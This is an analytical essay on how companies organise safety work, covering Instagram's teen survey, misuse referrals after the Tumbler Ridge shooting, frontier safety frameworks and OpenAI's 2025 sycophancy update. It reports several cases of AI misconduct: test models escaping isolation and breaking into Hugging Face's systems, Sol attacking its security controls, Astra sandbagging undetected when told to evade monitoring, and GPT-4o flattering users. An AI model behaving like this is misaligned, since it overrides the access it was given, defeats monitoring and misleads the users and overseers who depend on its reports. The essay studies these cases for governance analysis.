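In November 2020, Béjar and colleagues on Instagram's well-being team proposed that the company measure "bad experiences" as users defined them and set goals for reducing them. Managers did not accept the whole proposal, but they provided resources for a survey called BEEF, after the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. The survey's design and results appear in slides from 2021, which entered the court record in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta in 2024 (Instagram, 2024).

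Researchers surveyed a random sample of users between 27 June and 8 July 2021. Béjar puts the number at hundreds of thousands of people worldwide. The survey covered 22 problems, and each person answered questions about five, chosen at random. For each problem, people could answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". The middle option was meant to stop people from reporting older events as recent. People who reported recent problems answered further questions about one of them, such as where in the app it had happened and whether they felt supported.

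The survey was also part of an experiment in which Instagram withheld the well-being team's latest changes from one group of users, the holdout group. The researchers compared this group's answers with everyone else's. People who had the changes were less likely to report seeing disturbing violence and more likely to worry about how Instagram used their data. The researchers could therefore use the survey to tell whether a safety feature had made a difference that users noticed.

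These are the main results for users aged 13 to 15:

| Experience on Instagram in the past seven days | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Saw nudity or sexual images they did not want to see | 19% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent, bloody or disturbing images that bothered them | 13% |
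| Were the target of bullying | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8% |

Béjar's first email to Zuckerberg gave a higher figure for unwanted advances, 24.4%. According to his notes, this was a share of the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, and the researchers later corrected it to a share of all teenagers. The court slides support the correction. They show that 54.1% of 13- to 15-year-olds had at least one problem, and 24.4% of 54.1% is 13.2%.

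Other departments might not have noticed the unwanted advances. Across all ages, 68.6% of people who reported one said it came through direct messages, and 93.8% said it came from a stranger. Unwanted advances were also among the problems least likely to discourage people from posting, so a manager who watched only how much people posted would have had little warning.

Béjar also told Zuckerberg that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in the past week, that 1% of them had reported it, and that 2% of those reports led Instagram to take the content down. On those figures, Instagram removed a post after 2 in every 10,000 bad experiences. But the 51% is a poor measure of abuse, because the 22 problems included seeing too many advertisements, the app crashing and posts reaching too few people, which nobody would expect users to report as abuse. It also underestimates how many people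 had any of the 22 problems, since each person was asked about only five. The figures for individual problems are much better evidence.

### Meta's reply

Meta disputes that it had to choose between surveys and prevalence. In *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), its spokesman Andy Stone called the supposed conflict "absurd" and said the company had acted on both and was still working on them. Internal documents partly support him. Before BEEF, Meta ran a regular survey called TRIPS, which asked users about nudity, bullying, hate speech and other problems. Its internal guide includes a page for teams that wanted to base their goals on the survey.

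Stone also objected, correctly, that the survey did not precisely define unwanted advances. The question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and a teenager might have had in mind anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for naked pictures. The large share of advances from strangers makes it less likely that most were awkward flirting between classmates, although that share covers all ages. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected more broadly, calling self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition reported by Claims Journal (2026). People do misremember, and those who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In this one, only 67.5% of respondents got as far as giving their age.

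These objections are good reasons to ask a better question in the next survey, and the researchers planned a second round for December 2021. But prevalence can't replace the survey, because reviewers looking at posts can't tell which messages a teenager wanted.

Meta had data on unwanted advances by the autumn of 2021, but tracking a risk also requires deciding what result will trigger action. Béjar told senators two years later that Meta had still not set a goal for reducing the harm. He and a colleague blamed middle managers who had built their careers on small improvements in prevalence and did not want to hear that the approach was failing. If they are right, new data alone won't change what a company tracks, and the targets of the managers above the team matter more. This account comes from people who lost the argument, and Béjar has since testified for the states suing Meta, as NPR's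 *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reported. He places the responsibility higher still, with Zuckerberg.

### Countries that get less attention

Prevalence is usually an average over many countries, so it can also hide a large increase in a small market. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of a platform's views, and prevalence there triples from 5 to 15 views in 10,000. The worldwide figure rises only from 5 to 5.1. A manager with a worldwide target would do more to meet it by making a small improvement in a large market than by fixing the problem in that country.

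Sophie Zhang was a data scientist who worked on fake likes and followers at Facebook until September 2020. Julia Carrie Wong told her story in the Guardian in 2021, in *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics*. In 2018 Zhang found that someone who ran the Facebook page of Juan Orlando Hernández, then president of Honduras, also controlled hundreds of pages made to look like ordinary people and used them to applaud his posts. Facebook allowed each person only one account but let them run many pages, so its limit on accounts did not cover the scheme. The company took nearly a year to remove the network after Zhang reported it.

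Zhang raised the delay with Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work. Rosen answered that there were hundreds or thousands of types of abuse, and that the company should start with the most important countries and whatever was driving prevalence. That is a reasonable way to divide limited staff, and it explains why Honduras had to wait. Facebook rejected Zhang's description of its priorities and pointed to more than 100 deceptive networks it had taken down worldwide.

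Documents that another former employee, Frances Haugen, gave to the press show the same pattern in working hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's staff and contractors spent over 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content. Only 13% of that time went to content from outside the United States, although about nine in ten of Facebook's daily users lived outside the US and Canada. The company replied that such figures left out its independent fact-checking partners, most of whom work in other countries. Their work narrows the gap by an unknown amount.

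In all these cases, the harm broke or nearly broke a rule, and the evidence was on the company's servers. But nobody had time to look for it, and nobody had a target that rewarded looking for it.

### Misuse reports at AI companies

AI companies also publish accounts of misuse, but these mostly describe cases. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, one of which had tried to smear Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Some of the scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less obviously foreign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

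OpenAI's reports on misuse help other companies and the police recognise a method. They can't show whether misuse is rising, because OpenAI chooses which cases to describe and doesn't give the share of conversations or accounts involved. An AI company also sees only part of a fraud. In a romance scam, it has a record of someone asking for a charming message, but not of the victim reading it on a dating site or sending money through a bank.

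When a company bans an account, it may not tell anyone outside the company. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ChatGPT had received hundreds of questions about biological weapons and poisons since the summer of 2025, and had answered some in detail that a person with a high-school education could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts without notifying investigators, according to *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a summary of the story for South Korean readers. OpenAI tests its models for this danger before release, but it has to decide separately what to do about users who ask such questions.

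OpenAI's rule for telling the police was narrow. Reviewers could refer a conversation if they found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI did not automatically refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy.

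### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, at a home and a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. On 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the company's part in the events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the usage rules. They also considered telling the police, but decided against it because they had not found "credible and imminent planning", which the rule at the time required. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

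The department therefore carried out most of the steps in its cycle. The company had a rule, its software detected a breach, people reviewed it, and the company enforced the rule. But the cycle tracks accounts, and the danger came from a person, who could still act after the account was gone.

Less is certain about what she and the chatbot discussed. In November 2026, the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and had joined in graphic violent fantasies (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). No one can know whether a call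 to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

O'Leary's letter described new criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can treat the risk as imminent, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria the company would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated systems are.

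O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed. The date matters because, if the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned. The letter does not mention any such review.

### Counting referrals to the police

Canadian politicians wanted more than a letter. In April, Solomon announced that the country's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols (Narcity, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

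Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that companies should disclose more about how they make these decisions instead of reporting more people. An invented example shows how a looser reporting rule can affect many people who aren't dangerous. Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts for violent content, and five of the users would go on to attack someone. If reviewers identify four of the five and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest, they report four dangerous people to the police along with about 1,000 others, many of whom were writing fiction or venting anger. A stricter rule would avoid most of those 1,000 mistaken reports but may also miss the four dangerous people.

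On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will tell users of any age about past mass attacks, and plans to let the chatbot end conversations in which someone becomes fixated on violence. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when nothing in their chats suggests that they intend harm.

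These changes followed a shooting and months of pressure from ministers. OpenAI has not linked any of them to a change in who manages its reviewers. The case fits the idea that a public disaster can change what a company tracks without anyone moving to a different department.

The figure of 200 is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or type of threat and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no earlier number to compare it with. The total could have risen because more users were dangerous, because the software improved or because reviewers had become more cautious. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*. To be informative, that report would need to include how many accounts reviewers considered, what the police found when they followed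 up, and the results of a second look at a sample of users whom OpenAI banned but did not refer, the group that Van Rootselaar was in from June 2025.

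## What does a research division track, and what does it leave out?

Trust and safety staff mostly learn about harm from what users have already done, while research staff can test a model before it has any users and look for harms that have never happened. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the most formal part of this work follows a frontier safety framework, a published document that lists the severe risks the company tests for and its response when a model becomes capable of causing them. The three frameworks mostly cover sudden, very large harms, such as a biological weapons attack, and none has a threshold for harm that builds up slowly in individual users.

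### From a worry to a release decision

A company turns a worry into a tracked risk in five steps. Safety researchers write a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen. They build evaluations to test whether a model has the abilities the harm requires. They set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the company must act. Engineers then add safeguards, and senior staff decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's Astra went through all five steps for cyberattacks in 2026.

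Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a threat model in which an AI model finds and exploits software flaws with no person guiding it. Someone could use such an AI model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. Attacks through zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, worried the company most because they are hard to predict. The Safety Advisory Group has to approve each threat model.

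OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The advisory group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, staff built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on it than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In the expert tests, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

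A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal. The advisory group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests.

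On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It did not confirm the level until 1 September.

The safeguards had to cover both malicious users and a model that attacks something on its own. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. To test what the models would do on their own, staff gave them very hard tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added automated monitors that read the model's reasoning and can stop its actions.

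In the last step, the advisory group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

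The tests clearly changed what OpenAI did, but it's less clear that the company followed its written rule. Version 2 requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still planning the update, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It described its new safeguards in detail, but OpenAI itself judged whether they met version 2's standard.

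### What the three companies track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also set thresholds and match safeguards to them. All three companies track biological and chemical weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but they disagree about much of the rest.

| Risk | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
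|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked, with separate thresholds for known and new weapons | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research, no threshold | No threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No separate threshold | Tracked |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Models that act against their developers' intentions | Under research, no threshold | Tracked, as sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Tracked, together with AI research |
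| Manipulation of people | Removed in April 2025 | No threshold | Tracked, when someone misuses a model for it on a large scale |

A company may still work on a risk that shows as a gap in the table. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, tests cyber abilities, and the company handles other harms through its usage rules and its research on social effects. But the policy sets no threshold at which a finding on those subjects would require action.

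Google DeepMind has also begun to track risks that are significant but not severe. Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for these risks, called "Tracked Capability Levels". So far they apply to weapons of mass destruction and to AI research and misalignment, but not to manipulation.

All three companies allow themselves to consider what their competitors have done, so even a measured threshold does not settle whether they release a model. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it judges how much risk its own model would add. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision.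 If their case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, those versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

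The company can still choose to stop, as a later update to the policy made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy allows such a pause whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

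### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

Persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked in its first framework, published in December 2023. The others were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four levels for it:

- **Low:** the model's content is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an average person.
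- **High:** it matches a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

OpenAI's main concern was that a model could make strong persuasion almost free. Persuasion of that kind normally takes a lot of human work, such as long conversations with individual voters. On paper, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower for persuasion after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower.

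OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025. It wrote that many of the problems with persuasion need "solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risk did not fit its new criteria for tracking. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed.

Persuasion probably met the requirement that a harm be "net new", because persuading people so cheaply on a mass scale seems to have been impossible in 2021. The severity requirement is more likely to have excluded it. In 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk to include severe harm to "many individuals", but version 2 requires thousands of victims or an enormous economic loss. Harm on that scale would be very hard to trace to persuasive messages. Persuasion also tends to work gradually, so it fits the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion poorly.

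In the same revision, OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a "Research Category". Staff still develop threat models and tests for such categories, and the Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether, though parts of the old category survived elsewhere. Deception is now part of research on models that undermine their safeguards, and tricking people into giving access is part of research on long-range autonomy. Both areas deal with models that escape control, and neither covers influence on the public.

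No single team took over the work. OpenAI pointed to:

- its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which bars the use of its products to manipulate political views
- a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying
- investigations of misuse, including influence operations
- research on persuasion and emotional well-being
- support for industry standards and state laws on labelling where online content comes from.

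Trust and safety, research, and public policy departments handle these tasks. The tasks may do more good than a test score, especially the investigations, which can shut down a real campaign. But investigators can find a campaign only after it has started, and their reports don't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the last one.

Critics focused on the tests OpenAI had dropped. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In the Open Markets Institute's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Courtney Radsch, a director at the institute, which campaigns against corporate monopolies, criticised OpenAI for no longer checking before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* thanked the company for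 publishing its plans but listed several fundamental disagreements.

OpenAI's argument about society has some merit. A laboratory test can show that people changed their answers to a questionnaire after talking to a model, but not what happens in an election, where both sides may have the same model and voters also listen to their friends. This is a reason to interpret the test modestly, but a company that stops testing before release loses the limited evidence it provides.

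Five months later, Google added the risk that OpenAI had removed. Its framework now covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants. Persuasion is therefore measurable enough for at least one leading lab to set a threshold for it. OpenAI (2026) has since included harmful manipulation in its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with legal duties.

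These decisions are evidence against a simple link between where a safety team sits and which risks it tracks. Technical safety staff at OpenAI tested for persuasion under the company's first framework, but OpenAI then dropped it in a later technical framework. Staff at Google DeepMind, also a research laboratory, began tracking it. If working in a research division made people overlook manipulation, Google's decision would be hard to explain. The criteria each company chose explain the difference better.

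### What researchers can do that others can't

Astra shows the main advantage of putting safety work in research. Staff could examine the model while it was still in training, when a department that depends on user reports would have had nothing to work with. Researchers can also change the training when they find a problem.

Research teams can also work on harms that have left no record. For example, there is no record of a chatbot helping to start a pandemic, but a company should act before that happens. OpenAI made this point in version 2, writing that it learns a lot about existing risks from past deployments, but that new risks may need safeguards before any harm has occurred.

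The record of this work is mixed, and the worst failure is the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests of its models' cybersecurity risks. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

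OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. The company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers were using better-protected models than its researchers were. OpenAI has since required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

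A safeguard can also lapse for a risk that a company has tracked for years. Anthropic's policy promises filters against requests for help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the company disclosed in August 2026 that these filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The paper puts the lapse at 11 months. We can't tell from the number of exchanges how many, if any, were dangerous. But the case shows why a company needs to check its safeguards as well as test its models. Anthropic's policy now requires regular reports that describe such lapses.

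The tests may also miss things. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, although the company thought this probably had little effect on its results. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

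Models may also learn to hide what they can do. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that when its staff told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. Astra was otherwise better than Sol at respecting restrictions, but a threshold is only useful if a model's test scores show when it has crossed it.

A legal or policy department would not obviously have handled any of these failures better, and lawyers could not have built the V8 test. But much of a research division's advantage comes from access to unreleased models, which a company can also give to people outside research. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. A safety team with its own reporting line could receive the same access, if it had people skilled enough to use it.

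### Harms that need time or large numbers

The main argument against leaving safety to researchers is that some harms cannot appear in a test before launch. Rare harms are also easy to miss. Suppose a chatbot causes a serious crisis in one user in 10,000, and researchers try it on 1,000 volunteers first. The chance that at least one volunteer has a crisis is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. If the company then releases the chatbot to 500 million people, about 50,000 of them will have one. Even if a volunteer did have a crisis, researchers could not tell from a single case whether the chatbot had caused it.

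Short tests can also miss problems that take months to appear. The man in the earlier example had talked to a chatbot for three months before he stopped answering his friends. An afternoon-long test would have recorded him enjoying the conversation. A larger group of volunteers would not help unless the researchers followed them for months.

Capability tests can also miss the effects of everyday use, because they measure the most a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out. That is the right approach for weapons, since an attacker will try hard. But a user may come to depend on a chatbot because of what it does in thousands of ordinary conversations, such as agreeing too readily or always being available. A model could score low on a manipulation test and still have this effect.

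The harm a tool does also depends on its social setting. A tool that writes convincing essays may do little harm to one student but a great deal to a school where everyone uses it. Researchers would have to study the school to find out, and most of what they learned would be about teachers, exams and parents.

The frameworks reinforce these limits. OpenAI's criteria favour harms that are sudden, new and enormous. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for development and release. This judgement covers only the severe risks in its framework, and the company has other rules for other harms. Slow harms have no threshold of their own, so they cannot change this judgement.

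Researchers can still study slow harms, for example by recruiting people for long studies, and OpenAI's safety tests already go beyond the tracked categories. Some of the tests for Astra used difficult requests from earlier users, including some where the danger came from the wider context of a conversation. Staff also checked whether the model treated users under 18 appropriately. OpenAI reported that Astra was safer than Sol on all of these tests.

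However, that is a comparison with the previous model, and a bad result can improve and still be bad. OpenAI's safety overview gave no level of harm in these conversations at which the company would have delayed Astra. OpenAI had published such a level for cyberattacks more than a year earlier.

Better criteria could close part of this gap without moving anyone to another department. For example, a company could set a threshold for lost friendships among heavy users. Researchers could design the study, but it would take a long time to run. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it was releasing models more often than ever and therefore needed tests that could keep up. A six-month study might finish after the company had replaced the model, so it would work better as a continuous check on people who already use the product. Researchers would need the product teams' usage records to run that check.

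## What happens when safety sits inside product teams?

Safety staff who join a product team can use its records and influence a feature from early design to launch. But they work among people whom the company judges largely by growth, and sometimes they have to meet growth targets themselves.

### Launch reviews, A/B tests and growth targets

A launch review is the set of checks that a product must pass before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that new versions of ChatGPT's model went through in the spring of 2025:

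- **Offline evaluations:** staff ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding and general conversation.
- **Expert testing:** experienced staff talked to the model at length and judged whether its manner seemed right. They called these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations:** the model had to pass tests that mostly concerned malicious users, along with questions on subjects such as suicide.
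- **A/B tests:** a small number of users got the new version, and staff compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI also tested whether models made things up or deceived people, but it used those results mainly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

An A/B test gives good evidence about the outcomes staff choose to record. If a new version gets more thumbs-up ratings, users probably like its answers more. But a user who is pleased to hear that his business plan is brilliant will also click the thumbs-up, and if the plan fails, he may not lose his savings until long after the test has ended.

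Usage figures became important at OpenAI only after ChatGPT took off, according to a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). In early 2023 Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, wanted to know how often people used it, and the company hired an audience-measurement firm to find out. Turley recalled that this was controversial because researchers had cared more about whether their demonstrations were impressive. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. An OpenAI spokesperson told the reporters that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but the measure would also count the lonely man in the earlier example as a returning user.

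Launch dates add to the pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from their tests in 2026. The article says executives told them that testing had to move quickly to keep the release on time.

### Why a measured goal draws effort from an unmeasured one

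In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published an argument, now called the multitask argument, about employees who have more than one job to do. It runs as follows:

1. An employee divides limited time and attention between several tasks.
2. The employer can measure the results of one task but not the other, so it can reward only the first.
3. An extra hour on the rewarded task now benefits the employee more than an extra hour on the other, so the employee moves hours across.
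4. A stronger reward moves more hours. If the neglected task is valuable enough, the employer would do better with a weak reward or a fixed salary.

Holmström and Milgrom gave the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

Suppose a product team has 100 hours a week to divide between increasing engagement (how much people use the product) and reducing harm. The first hours on either task do the most good. Spending *e* hours on engagement is worth 3√*e* points to the company and its users, and spending *h* hours on harm reduction is worth 4√*h*. Only the engagement points appear on a dashboard.

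| Reward for engagement | Hours on engagement | Hours on harm reduction | Engagement points | Harm-reduction points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and staff divide their time as well as possible | 36 | 64 | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Moderate | 64 | 36 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Strong | 100 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The total value of the team's work falls by 40% while its dashboard score rises from 18 to 24 to 30, so a manager who sees only the dashboard would think the team was improving. This can happen even if everyone on the team cares about harm. In the middle row, staff still spend more than a third of their time on preventing it.

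Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward should be. When the employer cannot measure the second task at all, the best bonus rate for the first is proportional to

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the first and second tasks, and k is the effort that leaves the second task for each unit added to the first. If an extra hour of engagement work is worth 3 points, an extra hour of harm reduction is worth 4, and every hour added to one comes out of the other (k = 1), the result is −1. The company should then pay no bonus for engagement.

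Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, then use strong rewards only in the first. By this reasoning, a company should not give the same people both a growth target and responsibility for preventing harm. But a separate safety team would still need engineers with growth targets to fix the problems it finds.

The conclusion is weaker when the two tasks help each other. A chatbot that makes fewer factual mistakes may keep more of its users, so a growth target could also encourage accuracy. The problem is worst for harms that users enjoy, at least at first, such as flattery.

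### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it much more sycophantic. Users soon complained that it praised absurd ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it told one person that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

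OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test new versions before release.

OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, was much more detailed. During reinforcement learning, the reward for an answer depends on several signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

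The offline evaluations and A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch review had no test for sycophancy, although the company's own rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. Managers chose to rely on the favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

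The two written accounts leave out some of what employees told the Times. The version that OpenAI released had beaten several others in A/B tests, and four employees said that its users were more likely to return daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to that version. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. Either way, the people who noticed the problem had no test result to support them and could not stop the launch.

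The multitask argument applies to two parts of this case. The training rewarded the model for something easy to count, and the model produced more of it. Managers then gave a measured benefit more weight than an unmeasured harm. But these events don't show that a different reporting line would have led to a different decision. A safety team outside the product organisation would also have lacked a test for sycophancy, even though the problem was measurable and Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

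Sam Altman acknowledged that the version OpenAI restored also flattered people too much. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because switching to an older version would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in its launch reviews and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Three months later, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first results. Staff had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Results from real conversations matter more, because a model trained on such scores can learn to score well without becoming more honest. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of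 answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

OpenAI began to measure the harm within months, after a public embarrassment, using the product team's experiments. It did not need to move the safety staff to another department first.

### How many users are in distress?

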